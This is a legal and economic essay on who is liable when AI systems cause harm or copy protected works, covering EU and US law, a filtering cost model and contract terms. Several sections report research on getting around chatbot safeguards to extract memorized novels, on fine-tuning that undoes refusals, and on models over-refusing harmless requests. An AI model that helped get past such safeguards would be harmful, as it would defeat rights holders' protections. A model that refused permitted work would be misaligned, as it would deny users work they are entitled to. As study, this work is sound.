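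When a user injures someone, the most important new European rule is the Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. The 1985 directive it replaces left doubt about software. The new one expressly covers software, including AI systems, so European courts will not have to repeat the American argument over whether a chatbot is a product. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, which should protect hobbyists but not necessarily a company that publishes model weights to promote its paid services.

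A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use, including some misuse. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This is difficult when only the provider understands the system, so courts can order the provider to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the injured person shows that it is likely.

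Under another provision, a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because a third person's act also contributed to the damage. Suppose the man who asked a chatbot for a plan to hurt his neighbour lives in Lyon. If the neighbour proves that the chatbot was defective and that the defect helped cause the injury, the provider owes full compensation and must then try to recover a share from the attacker. The provider can still argue that one customer's violence does not make a chatbot defective, or that the attack would have happened anyway.

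The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. A classmate depicted naked would have to show more than distress. A person who lost savings to an AI-written fraud could not use the directive, and neither could the owner of the plumber character.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with some of the remaining cases. It covered fault-based claims under each country's own law, against careless users as well as providers. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew the proposal later that year. Victims whose losses fall outside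 the product rules must therefore prove fault and causation under national laws that differ between countries.

### Reasonable care or intent

Suppose an image service knows that its subscribers often generate pictures of the plumber, and could block his name in an afternoon but has not. It has never advertised the character. In the United States, *Cox* protects the service from contributory liability if the subscribers made the pictures. Under the Hangzhou court's reasoning, the service would probably be liable because it knew and did nothing. It would probably also be liable under *YouTube and Cyando*, if that decision extends to generated pictures.

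The contrast with American law is smaller than it looks, because the intent rule matters only if the user made the copy. The courts in Munich and Guangzhou reached direct liability quickly, partly because neither had to apply anything like the volitional conduct rule. An American court that adopted Pager's test would reach much the same result.

Awards also differ in size. The Guangzhou company paid about $1,400 in damages for copying one of the most famous characters in Asia, while statutory damages in the United States can reach $150,000 for a single work. An American provider is less likely to lose on secondary liability but could owe far more if it does. European copyright owners can also obtain court orders against intermediaries whose services other people use to infringe, without showing that the intermediaries did anything wrong. An owner who mainly wants the infringing images to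 stop therefore has less need to prove that the provider is liable.

A duty of care is attractive when the precaution is cheap and only the provider can take it, but nobody knows in advance how much care is enough. By contrast, a company can read Justice Thomas's opinion, check its advertisements and be fairly confident of its position. The Guangzhou company blocked the character's name, but the court found that it should have blocked another name too. A large provider can employ people to compile lists of such names, while a small one may block anything that resembles a superhero, including characters its customers invented. Apart from the EU's rule for upload sites, the duties in these rulings hardly address lawful pictures that a filter blocks.

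A provider that hosts its model can adjust its filters by country, so that a prompt that produces a picture in Texas is refused in Bavaria. An open-weight developer publishes the same file for everyone, and until the appeals in *GEMA* and *Getty* are over, it cannot be sure whether that file is only a tool that others may misuse or is itself an infringing copy in some countries.

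## What each rule gives providers and users reason to do: an economic model

Liability rules determine who pays after a harm and influence what people do beforehand. Economists have studied this effect for decades, mostly for employers, accountants and internet companies. Their theories, together with some simple arithmetic, help explain why an AI provider might filter too little under one rule and too much under another, and what it would take to deter users.

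### The cheapest precaution

One common principle is that liability should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in his work on accidents in the 1960s and 1970s. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Who Moderates the Moderators* notes that the law sometimes holds an intermediary liable on this basis for harm someone else caused.

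A user who knowingly asks for a copy of a famous character can prevent the copying most easily, by not asking, and is therefore the least-cost avoider. But if the user only asks for a plumber and doesn't recognize the character the model produces, the provider is better placed to prevent the copying, because it can test its model and block close matches.

The principle works only if the chosen party responds to the threat of paying. Many users are hard to find, and others have little money. Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof" problem in 1986. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) summarizes his conclusion that people with few assets take too little care and engage in risky activities too often. A user with only $2,000 would pay the same amount for causing $50,000 of harm as for causing $2,000.

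The law can then turn to a gatekeeper, such as an accountant who could have stopped a client's fraud. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when people should be liable for misconduct that they might be able to prevent but neither commit nor mainly profit from. In *Indirect Liability for Copyright Infringement*, Landes and Lichtman (2003) asked the same question about companies that make photocopiers and personal computers.

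*Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) explains when the law need not hold a gatekeeper liable for harm someone else causes. Its example is a shop whose delivery driver might cause an accident. If victims can identify the driver, the driver can afford to pay, and the driver and the shop can easily bargain, it hardly matters which of them is liable, because they will agree on who inspects the van and adjust the driver's wages to match. But if the driver has no money, the shop gains by leaving the liability with him, since victims can then collect very little.

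An AI provider whose users have no money is in the same position as the shop. A developer and a deployer, by contrast, are usually businesses that can bargain and pay. Lee and colleagues point out that copyright compliance depends on coordination between companies at different stages of the supply chain. A developer and a deployer can arrange that coordination by contract. Whether the law holds the developer or the deployer liable should therefore matter less than whether it holds the provider or the user liable, unless the developer or deployer is a start-up with few assets.

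Even when the wrongdoers are out of reach, Lichtman and Posner want a further reason to hold someone else liable. That party may be able to detect or deter the wrong, or liability may usefully lead it to do less of a risky activity. A shop that pays for unavoidable delivery accidents, for example, will charge more for delivery and send out fewer vans. Neither reason is conclusive. A telephone company could catch crank callers by monitoring its lines, but the monitoring would invade people's privacy and interrupt many legitimate calls.

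### Why a company may block too much

A company that pays for its customers' wrongs may block too many lawful uses, because its customers bear most of the loss. *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (Hamdani 2002) illustrates this with a website of photographs. Each photograph is worth 200 to the site's owner, and one in ten infringes copyright and causes harm of 1,000. The owner can choose between two filters, each costing 20 per photograph. The cautious filter catches half of the infringing photographs. The aggressive one catches 60% but also removes a tenth of the lawful photographs.

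An owner who runs the site herself and must pay for infringement will choose the cautious filter, which leaves her with 120 per photograph instead of 110. A hosting company that receives a fixed fee will choose the aggressive filter, because its damages and filtering costs are then 60 per photograph instead of 70, and it loses nothing when lawful pictures are removed.

How far a company's interests diverge from its customers' depends on how it earns money. Hamdani contrasts auction sites, which take a percentage of each sale and so lose revenue when they remove a lawful listing, with universities that give students free internet access. An image service that sells credits for individual pictures is more like the auction site, while a free service or one with an unlimited monthly plan is closer to the university.

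### A service with three choices

The following example applies this reasoning to AI. All its figures are invented.

A hosted service receives 1,000,000 requests a year. A thousand of them each cause $5,000 of harm, for a total of $5 million. Each lawful request is worth $5 to the provider and $15 to the user. The provider can use no filter, a basic one, or a strict one that catches more misuse but also blocks many more lawful requests.

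| | No filter | Basic filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the filter | $0 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Harms that still happen | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |
| Cost of those harms | $5,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| Lawful requests blocked | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Value of those requests | $0 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| **Total cost to society** | **$5,000,000** | **$1,600,000** | **$2,750,000** |

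The basic filter is the best choice for society. The strict filter prevents another $750,000 of harm, but it costs $100,000 more to run and blocks another 90,000 lawful requests worth $1.8 million, so switching to it produces a net loss of $1.15 million.

The provider's costs are different because it loses only $5 for each lawful request it blocks. Before any damages, the basic filter costs it $450,000 and the strict one $1 million. The next table adds the damages the provider would owe under five rules.

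| Rule | No filter | Basic filter | Strict filter | Provider's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | $0 | $450,000 | $1,000,000 | None |
| Liability only for intent | $0 | $450,000 | $1,000,000 | None |
| Liability for the 10% of harms that victims report | $500,000 | $550,000 | $1,025,000 | None |
| Negligence, with the basic filter as reasonable care | $5,000,000 | $450,000 | $1,000,000 | Basic |
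| Full liability | $5,000,000 | $1,450,000 | $1,250,000 | Strict |

Immunity, such as section 230 provides where it applies, gives the provider no reason to pay for a filter. The intent rule in *Cox* has the same effect on a provider that is sure nobody can accuse it of encouraging infringement. Ten economists and lawyers, including Kenneth Arrow, Ian Ayres and Gary Becker, raised an earlier version of this problem in *Brief of Amici Curiae Kenneth J. Arrow et al*, which supported the copyright owners in *Grokster*. They argued that if lawful uses alone make a company immune, it has no incentive to discourage infringement even when doing so would be cheap.

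Liability for reported harms nearly changes the provider's choice. The basic filter would save $400,000 in damages but cost $450,000. Section 512 is more lenient than the rule in the table because a host can avoid damages altogether by promptly removing what victims report.

Negligence produces the best result if the court knows which filter is best. The provider pays nothing to the 200 victims whose harms the basic filter misses, who lose $1 million in total. If the court mistakenly required the strict filter, the provider would install that one instead. It might even do so before a court ruled, because a provider with the basic filter risks $1 million in damages for the remaining harms. It would pay the extra $550,000 for the strict filter if it thought a court was more than 55% likely to require it.

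Full liability is easier for a court to apply, because the court needs to know only how much harm occurred. But the provider then chooses the strict filter, which saves it $200,000 and leaves society $1.15 million worse off than the basic filter would. The strict filter is still much better for society than no filter, so the example does not support immunity.

### Three ways to reduce over-blocking

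Hamdani suggests reducing the damages. In the example, the provider chooses the basic filter if it expects to pay for about 11% to 73% of the harm, so a court wouldn't need to set the damages very precisely.

The range depends on what the provider loses by blocking lawful requests. If it sells unlimited subscriptions and blocking those requests loses it no revenue, the strict filter costs only $100,000 more than the basic one. The provider then chooses the basic filter only if it expects to pay for between 10% and about 13% of the harm. For this reason, Hamdani recommends reduced damages only for companies that lose money on each item they remove. In his photograph example, reducing damages would not help the hosting company choose correctly, because the aggressive filter costs no more and always lowers the damages it pays.

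For other companies, he would have courts or regulators decide how much monitoring is reasonable, or have lawmakers help companies and customers resolve their conflicting interests by contract. A customer might pay more for a service that reviews borderline requests. Competition may also help, because customers leave services that refuse too much. But customers can't easily compare how often each service refuses lawful requests before they subscribe.

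Lichtman and Posner doubt that over-blocking is a good reason to reduce liability. They compare internet providers to restaurants, which benefit neighbouring businesses by drawing crowds, and say this is no reason for health inspectors to ignore dirty kitchens. If internet access benefits other people, they argue, the government should subsidize it rather than reduce providers' liability.

A subsidy could correct the provider's choice in the example, but it would have to reward the provider for serving requests, not just for signing up customers. Paying the missing $15 for every request served would make the strict filter unattractive, but it would cost the government nearly $15 million a year to avoid a loss of $1.15 million.

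Hua and Spier seem to reach the opposite conclusion about wrongly blocked customers. Their model concerns a platform that serves both harmful and safe businesses and can spend money on detecting the harmful ones. When they allow for mistakes, the platform has less incentive to screen, because it loses revenue from safe businesses, and the best level of platform liability is the same or higher. The results differ because their platform can charge safe businesses nearly everything the service is worth to them, while the provider in the example here keeps only a quarter of the value. If it earned more than about $7.22 per lawful request instead of $5, it would choose the basic filter even under full liability. Whether full liability leads to over-blocking therefore depends heavily on how much the provider earns per lawful request, which courts usually don't know, though providers do.

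The model also shows why higher prices may not keep bad customers away. An unfiltered service could cover all the harm in the example by adding $5 to the price of every request. Someone who gains $150 from a misuse would still pay the extra $5, while a lawful user who wanted the picture less might not.

Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue more generally in *Foundations for Platform Liability* that the fear of discouraging useful services should influence the size of damages and the choice between strict liability and negligence, but should not lead lawmakers to rule out liability. The example supports them, since either reduced damages or a negligence rule can lead the provider to adopt the basic filter, while immunity cannot.

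### Making users pay

Suppose each harmful user gains $150 from a misuse, and victims make users pay the full $5,000 in 2% of cases. The expected payment is $100, so misuse is still worthwhile for the user. Victims must succeed in more than 3% of cases to deter it, because 3% of $5,000 is $150.

Arrow and colleagues note that higher awards can make up for a low success rate. With a 2% rate, an award above $7,500 would be enough, and American statutory damages for copyright infringement can be several times that amount. But a user with only $4,000 can't lose more than that, so at a 2% rate the expected loss is at most $80, however large the award. For that user, the success rate would have to exceed 3.75%.

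The success rate depends partly on the provider's records. Suppose victims discover 40% of misuse, trace the user in half of those cases, and collect from one in ten of the users they trace. Multiplying these figures gives the 2% rate. If better records let victims trace the user in 80% of discovered cases, the rate rises to 3.2%, just enough to deter a user who can pay in full. But if victims discovered only 20% of misuse, even perfect records would leave the rate at 2%.

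A hosted provider can have records that connect a copy to the user who made it. An owner who finds a copied character on a shirt can ask a court to order the provider to search its stored pictures for a match. A match would lead to an account, and the payment details might reveal the user's name. This fails if the provider has already deleted its copy or if the user paid anonymously. If the user ran an open-weight model on a home computer, the developer has no stored pictures to search.

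The records can also protect innocent users, for example by showing that somebody asked only for a plumber. But under an intent rule the provider has little reason to keep them for either purpose. Storage costs money, and the records might contain evidence against the provider. Lawmakers who want users to bear responsibility may therefore have to require providers to keep records, or make keeping them a condition of a safe harbor.

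The threat of losing an account can deter even a user who has no money. If the provider catches half of all misuse and closes accounts worth $400 to their users, the expected loss from misuse is $200, which exceeds the $150 gain. This works only if a banned user can't open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did.

If accountability deterred enough users from misuse, the provider could do without the filter. The basic filter prevents $4 million of harm and costs society $600,000. Once accountability had deterred more than 85% of misuse, the filter would cost more than the harm it prevented.

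### Privacy

Keeping records reduces every user's privacy, although only one request in a thousand is harmful. With the basic filter in place, the remaining harm comes to $1 million, or about $1 per request. Even if records deterred all of that harm, they would be worth keeping only if users valued the lost privacy at less than about $1 per request. The loss probably matters to someone who asks a chatbot about a divorce or a sexually transmitted infection, though it may not matter to someone who asks for a cartoon.

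Lichtman and Posner, writing about computer viruses, suggest ways to reduce the loss of privacy when internet providers keep records. Providers could encrypt the records, delete them after a period, and log the size and timing of a communication but not its contents. Under their proposal, officials would not need a court's permission to order a company to preserve records, but they would need a court order to read them.

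Some of these suggestions suit AI better than others. The size and timing of a request would reveal little about whether someone copied a character. A provider could instead delete each picture and keep a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the image. This would let an owner trace a close copy while revealing less about everyone else. The fingerprint would not help a victim who needs to prove what a chatbot said.

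### Rules that reward ignorance

A rule based on knowledge can discourage a provider from looking for misuse. Under the earlier rule, the provider pays for the 10% of harms that victims report. If it must also pay for harms it discovers itself, an internal audit that uncovered half of the 1,000 harms would raise its damages from $500,000 to $2.5 million. Installing the basic filter afterwards would reduce the total to $950,000, still nearly twice what the provider would pay without the audit.

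Securities lawyers and accountants are similarly tempted not to investigate their clients. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal to counter this "head-in-the-sand" approach, partly by lowering the threshold at which such gatekeepers must act. The Hangzhou court's approach to AI has a comparable effect. Because the court considers what a platform *should* have known, not looking is no defence if a reasonable company would have looked.

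Lichtman and Posner would extend this suspicion to companies that deliberately limit their own control. They criticize taxi firms that register each cab as a separate company, and think courts should be sceptical of a business that says it designed its technology so that it cannot monitor users. The argument is persuasive when the design serves only to avoid liability. But a company that encrypts chats or publishes a model's weights often has good reasons unrelated to liability, and a court may not be able to tell which reason led to the decision.

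### Small entrants and open weights

A filter that is worth its cost for a large service may be wasteful for a small one. Suppose a new company handles 100,000 requests a year, a tenth of the original number, and 100 of them cause harm. If the basic filter still costs $400,000 and blocking lawful requests adds $20,000, society bears $420,000 in costs to prevent $400,000 of harm. If a negligence rule required every provider to use this filter, the new company would spend four fifths of its $500,000 revenue on it.

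Full liability would be worse for the entrant. Its cheapest option would be to install no filter and pay $500,000 in damages, which is all its revenue. It would presumably close, even though the $500,000 of harm its service causes is less than the value it creates for lawful users and itself, about $2 million before running costs. An entrant with almost no assets might instead stay open and ignore the risk, because it too would be judgment-proof.

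This disadvantage would largely disappear if the entrant could buy filtering from another company for 40 cents a request. Courts could also consider a company's size when deciding what care is reasonable, though victims may object to recovering less for the same injury because the company that contributed to it was small.

Open-weight developers can prevent misuse only through what they do before publishing a model. Full liability for everything users do would discourage many developers from publishing, because they would pay for the harms but earn nothing from most lawful uses. With immunity, they would have no financial reason to take even cheap precautions before release. A negligence rule limited to those precautions would avoid both problems, but courts would have to judge a training decision the developer may have made years before the injury.

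Open weights can also reduce the harm that other providers' filters prevent, because someone refused by a hosted service may run the same request on an open-weight model at home. If half of the people stopped by the basic filter did this, the filter would prevent $2 million of harm instead of $4 million, which is still well above its cost. But a provider facing full liability would value the filter as if it prevented the full $4 million, because the provider pays only for harm done with its own service.

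### How far to trust the model

In the example, a provider protected from liability would not filter at all, yet all eleven hosted image models that Hoag and colleagues tested refused some requests. Providers may want to protect their reputations, prepare for lawsuits in other countries, or prevent uses they object to. Technology Liberation Front (2012) presents a working paper that makes a similar reply to Lichtman and Posner, arguing that internet providers had developed informal rules for preventing and punishing the spread of malware without any threat of liability. In the example, bad publicity alone would justify the basic filter if each harm the filter stopped would otherwise have cost the provider about $560 in lost business.

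Providers' concern for their reputation is a good reason to doubt that they respond only to damages, but a weaker reason to give them immunity, because it protects famous victims better than obscure ones. A provider may block requests for a studio's superhero after a week of bad headlines but do nothing for an illustrator whose work few people know.

The $20 figure for a lawful request is also questionable. Arrow and colleagues argue that courts should value a lawful use by comparing it with the alternatives. File-sharing software could distribute the Bible, for example, but people can already get free copies elsewhere. If a blocked user could easily get a similar picture from another service, the loss might be $2 instead of $20. The strict filter would then be best for society, because blocking the extra 90,000 requests would cost only $180,000. But the other service might serve harmful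 users just as readily, in which case both filters would prevent less harm.

The model also uses the same average harm of $5,000 whether someone copied a cartoon or planned a shooting. A provider would do better to filter requests about hurting a named person strictly and requests about plumbers more lightly. A single level of liability for all requests would probably be too high for some and too low for others.

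Victims can take precautions as well. Lichtman and Posner compare them to pedestrians, who should look before crossing even though careless drivers are liable. A studio can easily give providers a list of its characters, so reducing its damages if it never does may make sense. A person whose classmate turns her photograph into a fake nude has no comparably easy precaution, because she would have to keep her face off the internet.

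People also disagree about what kind of party an AI provider is. Hamdani assumes that internet companies should not pay for misconduct they cannot prevent, because their customers are the primary wrongdoers and the companies should not have to shrink their services because of it. That assumption suits a company that stores a customer's photographs better than one whose model draws the picture. If the provider partly causes the harm, there is a stronger economic case for making it pay even for the 50 harms that the strict filter misses, so that the price of the service reflects them.

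## What providers do in practice: filters, terms of service and indemnities

The large hosted services run several filters at once, although in theory a provider that nobody can hold liable has no reason to pay for one. They also write contracts that pass on the losses their filters fail to prevent. The filters miss things they are meant to block, and the contracts protect business customers much better than individuals.

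### Four places to filter

A provider can act on the training data, the prompt, the model's behaviour or the finished output.

Leaving a work out of the training data is the most thorough measure, because a model cannot reproduce a book it was never trained on, and the omission still works after someone downloads the weights. But famous works are hard to leave out because fans quote novels and draw superheroes all over the web. A developer that deletes the official copies will still collect many unofficial ones. A deployer that licenses someone else's model cannot use this measure.

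Checking prompts costs providers less than checking outputs. A provider can compile a list of characters' names and stop a matching request before the model produces anything. But tests by Hoag and colleagues showed that such a list misses requests that describe a character without naming it. The list also blocks parodies.

Developers can train the model itself to refuse requests, including ones that no list anticipates, but this training hides what the model has memorized without erasing it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 all refused direct requests for long passages from copyrighted books, but that fine-tuning could make them reproduce passages verbatim. A deployer that fine-tunes a model therefore cannot rely on safety tests the developer ran before the fine-tuning.

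A provider's last chance to catch infringement is to compare the output with known works. This works well for text and code, where a copy shares long strings with the original, but poorly for characters. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) points out that a picture can infringe by showing a character in a pose that appears in no existing picture, so a search for exact matches will miss it. Software that recognizes the character in any pose would catch more.

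### How much memorized text comes out

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent test of whether commercial chatbots reproduce books. In August and September 2025 they tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright, from four models. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, which excluded paraphrases and stock phrases. The results for the first Harry Potter novel varied greatly.

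| Model | Share of the novel reproduced | Cost of generating the text | Complied with the first direct request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | Yes |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | No |

The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1 before either model began reciting, and GPT-4.1 took about twenty times as many attempts as Claude. Even then, GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter. Gemini began without a bypass, although a filter against reciting copyrighted text interrupted some early trials.

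These are the best single runs, with different settings for each model, so they cannot be used to rank the companies. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. None of the models could continue a novel published in July 2025, after their training, which is good evidence that the successful runs drew on memory rather than lucky guesses. All four models are now more than a year old. The researchers warned the companies in September 2025, and their procedure still worked on some of the systems that December.

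How much the results hurt a provider in court depends on the legal theory. Someone who asks for a particular novel word for word has selected the work, so an American court following *Quizlet* could treat that person as the one who copied it, especially if they had to get around a refusal first. On that view, the Gemini and Grok results are worse for the provider than Claude's, because a plain request was enough to start the copying. The Munich court in *GEMA* also asked whether the model itself contained a copy. The user's effort hardly matters to that question, and the 95.8% figure is the most damaging.

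Open-weight models can memorize just as thoroughly. Ahmed and colleagues report that *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) recovered the same Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

None of this is a practical way to read a novel, since a paperback is complete and costs far less than $120. Accidental copying matters more to most users. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured it by giving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 ordinary writing tasks, such as a travel post or a tutorial, and searching a large collection of web text for matches to their output.

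Between 7% and 15% of the models' text belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. Fifty characters is about nine words, usually too little to infringe copyright. About 2.5% of the outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. At that rate, a million such requests would yield roughly a hundred long copies, which users would probably not recognize. Explanatory writing produced at least three times as much overlap as creative writing. People doing comparable writing tasks copied less, apart from some film reviewers who plagiarized.

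Those models are from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date, but the contrast with images is large. In the image tests by Hoag and colleagues, descriptions alone produced something recognizable more than a quarter of the time, though those descriptions were written to evoke a particular subject. Illustrators probably have more reason than novelists to worry about users copying their work unintentionally.

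### How often filters refuse lawful requests

Over-blocking is harder to measure because someone has to decide which requests deserved an answer. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 141 prompts about protein design, written in groups of three. Each group sets the same task for an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. The study ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models in May 2026.

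The models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the prompts. Some refusals were presumably correct, since a third of the prompts concerned the riskiest proteins. But another third concerned harmless ones, so a model that refused 94.6% of all prompts must have refused more than four fifths of the harmless ones.

Stricter models were not always more accurate. Grok 4.20 was best at separating the risky prompts from the harmless ones, although it ranked only seventh by how often it refused. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, so Weidener and colleagues infer that they came from the company's service as a whole, and not from the model weighing each request. If so, the same model might refuse much less when another company hosts it. The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and describe refusals as an obstacle to automated research,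 so they are not neutral about how many refusals are too many.

Outside such sensitive subjects the problem seems smaller. In August 2026, Jordan gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public collections (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*). Most of the prompts were harmless but looked suspicious, like a question about how to kill a computer process. Current models answer almost everything in the older collections of this kind, so those collections are now nearly useless for comparing models. Refusals were also inconsistent, so a provider that tests each prompt only once will get a misleading picture of its filter. Each model refused some prompts outside the harmful group on one attempt but answered them on another, and the number of such prompts ranged from 9 to 144.

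*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that newer generations of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models wrongly refused requests less often than older ones, but newer generations of Google's Gemma did so more often. In one task, a mid-sized Gemma 2 model wrongly refused about 13% of requests to judge offensiveness while playing a given persona.

These studies do not test the economic prediction that liability causes over-blocking. None of them measured copyright filters, and companies may be strict about toxins because they do not want to help anyone build a weapon, rather than because they fear having to pay damages.

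Older evidence from search engines is more relevant. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), sampled more than 108 million takedown requests, nearly all sent to Google's web search. In about 4% of cases, the targeted material clearly did not match the work the sender claimed to own. Nearly 30% of the requests were questionable in some way. A search engine that obeys a doubtful request keeps its safe harbor and loses very little, so it has little reason to contest the request.

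The people and software sending the notices made those mistakes, whereas an AI filter makes its own. Mistakes in the notices were also easier to study, because Google gave copies of the notices to a public archive, while there is no comparable public record of refused prompts.

### Sora 2, Grok and the timing of new filters

OpenAI's video app Sora 2 is the clearest example of a provider reversing its copyright policy under pressure. When the app launched in autumn 2025, copyright owners had to opt out by asking OpenAI to block a character or by filing takedown requests, according to Cartoon Brew. The Motion Picture Association objected that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said OpenAI was inviting "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits" in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025).

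Three days after the launch, chief executive Sam Altman said the app would switch to an opt-in system, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits*. Film studios had recently sued other makers of image and video generators. Legal risk probably played a part, given the speed and timing of the change, particularly since the *Cox* decision was months away and knowledge of infringement could still lead to contributory liability.

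But OpenAI had a commercial reason too. Altman's *Sora update #1* presents the change as a response to feedback from users and owners, many of whom supposedly liked the idea of "interactive fan fiction" but wanted to control it. In the same post, Altman promises to try sharing revenue with owners who allow their characters to appear. A company that hopes to license a studio's characters has reason to stop letting users generate them without permission, whatever a court might decide. Altman also warns that some unauthorized videos will get through.

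The Grok episode is stronger evidence that law shaped a filter. In January 2026, after users made huge numbers of sexualized pictures of women and children, xAI first limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. DW reports that the aim was to stop anonymous abuse. That month Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation, and California's attorney general was looking into possible violations of state law, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026).

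On January 14, the British prime minister told Parliament that X was acting to comply with UK law. X then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Crowell & Moring's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools* notes that Ofcom could fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue.

Public anger was intense that week, so the timing alone does not show how much X was responding to regulators rather than the public. Its wording suggests that regulators had some influence. X said it would block the generation of images of real people in bikinis and underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", and a company responding only to embarrassment would have had little reason to limit the filter to those places. But the threat in Britain was a regulator's fine for breaking a statutory duty, so the episode does not show that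 a damages rule like the one in *Cox* would have had a similar effect. The announcement also does not prove that the filter worked, and Virginia and Oregon were still suing over Grok's design ten months later.

After people complained and showed that a new version of its model could produce apparent infringements, Midjourney added a warning to its terms in December 2023. If a user knowingly infringed and cost the company money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You", as quoted in The Decoder's *Midjourney will find you and collect that money* (2023). The new term shifted the cost to users but did not make the images harder to produce.

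A better test of the economic theory would be to check whether providers have relaxed their copyright filters since *Cox*. Hoag and colleagues ran their image tests in March 2026, the month of the decision, so repeating their prompts now would give a rough answer. Relaxed filters would support the theory. If the filters haven't changed, the reason might be reputation, foreign law, or the continuing risk of claims that the provider made the copies itself.

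### What the contracts say

Consumer terms put the risk on the user. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbids infringing anyone's rights and makes users responsible for both their prompts and the outputs. It caps OpenAI's liability to a user at $100 or what the user paid in the last twelve months, whichever is greater. Businesses that accept these terms must also indemnify OpenAI, but individuals need not.

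Other companies require all users to indemnify them. Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) no longer threatens to track users down, but it requires them to cover the company's losses, including legal fees, from claims related to their use of the service. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) has a similar clause. These terms now cover Grok's own app and website, but not Grok on X, which has separate terms.

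Large business customers get better terms. Proskauer's *OpenAI's Copyright Shield Broadens User IP Indemnities for AI Created Content* reports that Microsoft, IBM, Google and OpenAI announced protection against intellectual property claims in autumn 2023. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain current versions of this promise, and ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, records a similar one in xAI's enterprise terms.

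| Contract | What the customer promises | What the provider promises about copyright claims |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | Not to infringe | No indemnity |
| Midjourney, all users | Not to infringe, and to cover Midjourney's losses | No indemnity |
| SpaceXSI, consumers | To obey the law, and to cover the company's losses | No indemnity |
| OpenAI, business and API customers | To use the filters provided, or lose the indemnity | To cover claims over outputs, with exclusions |
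| Anthropic, business customers | To cover claims over its inputs and prohibited uses | To cover claims over outputs and training data from paid use, with exclusions |

These indemnities have important exclusions. OpenAI's does not apply if the customer disabled, ignored or failed to use relevant filters, or if the customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. It also excludes outputs that the customer modified or combined with other companies' products, and trademark claims over the use of outputs in trade. Anthropic's exclusions are similar.

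If the seller of the plumber shirts were a business with one of these contracts, the provider could say that the seller should have recognized such a famous character. The indemnity would not cover a trademark claim over the shirts. The provider might even argue that the seller combined the picture with another company's product by printing it on that company's shirt. The indemnity would better protect a company that unknowingly published a marketing brochure containing three sentences from an obscure article.

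Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets the conditions for coverage. A business that builds a service on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI platform must instruct the model not to infringe, test for copied material, fix any significant problem, and keep a report to show Microsoft if there is a claim. Services that write open-ended text must also leave on a filter for protected text and another for attempts to get around the safeguards. If a customer lets text through before the filter has finished checking it, Microsoft will not cover passages that the filter flags afterwards.

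These conditions give deployers a direct financial reason to leave filters on, which *Cox* does not. They also fit Lichtman and Posner's theory, which would predict that, between two solvent businesses, the one that understands the filter will require its customer to use it. But the incentive is weaker for image generation, where Microsoft requires the instruction and the testing but no further content filter, even though image models readily draw famous characters.

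Consumer terms are harsher on users when agents are involved. OpenAI makes users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and expects users to supervise them in proportion to the possible consequences. SpaceXSI disclaims liability for agents' actions as far as the law allows. A user who told an agent to run a profitable shirt shop would have promised to supervise the decisions they meant to delegate.

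### Why contracts do not bind victims

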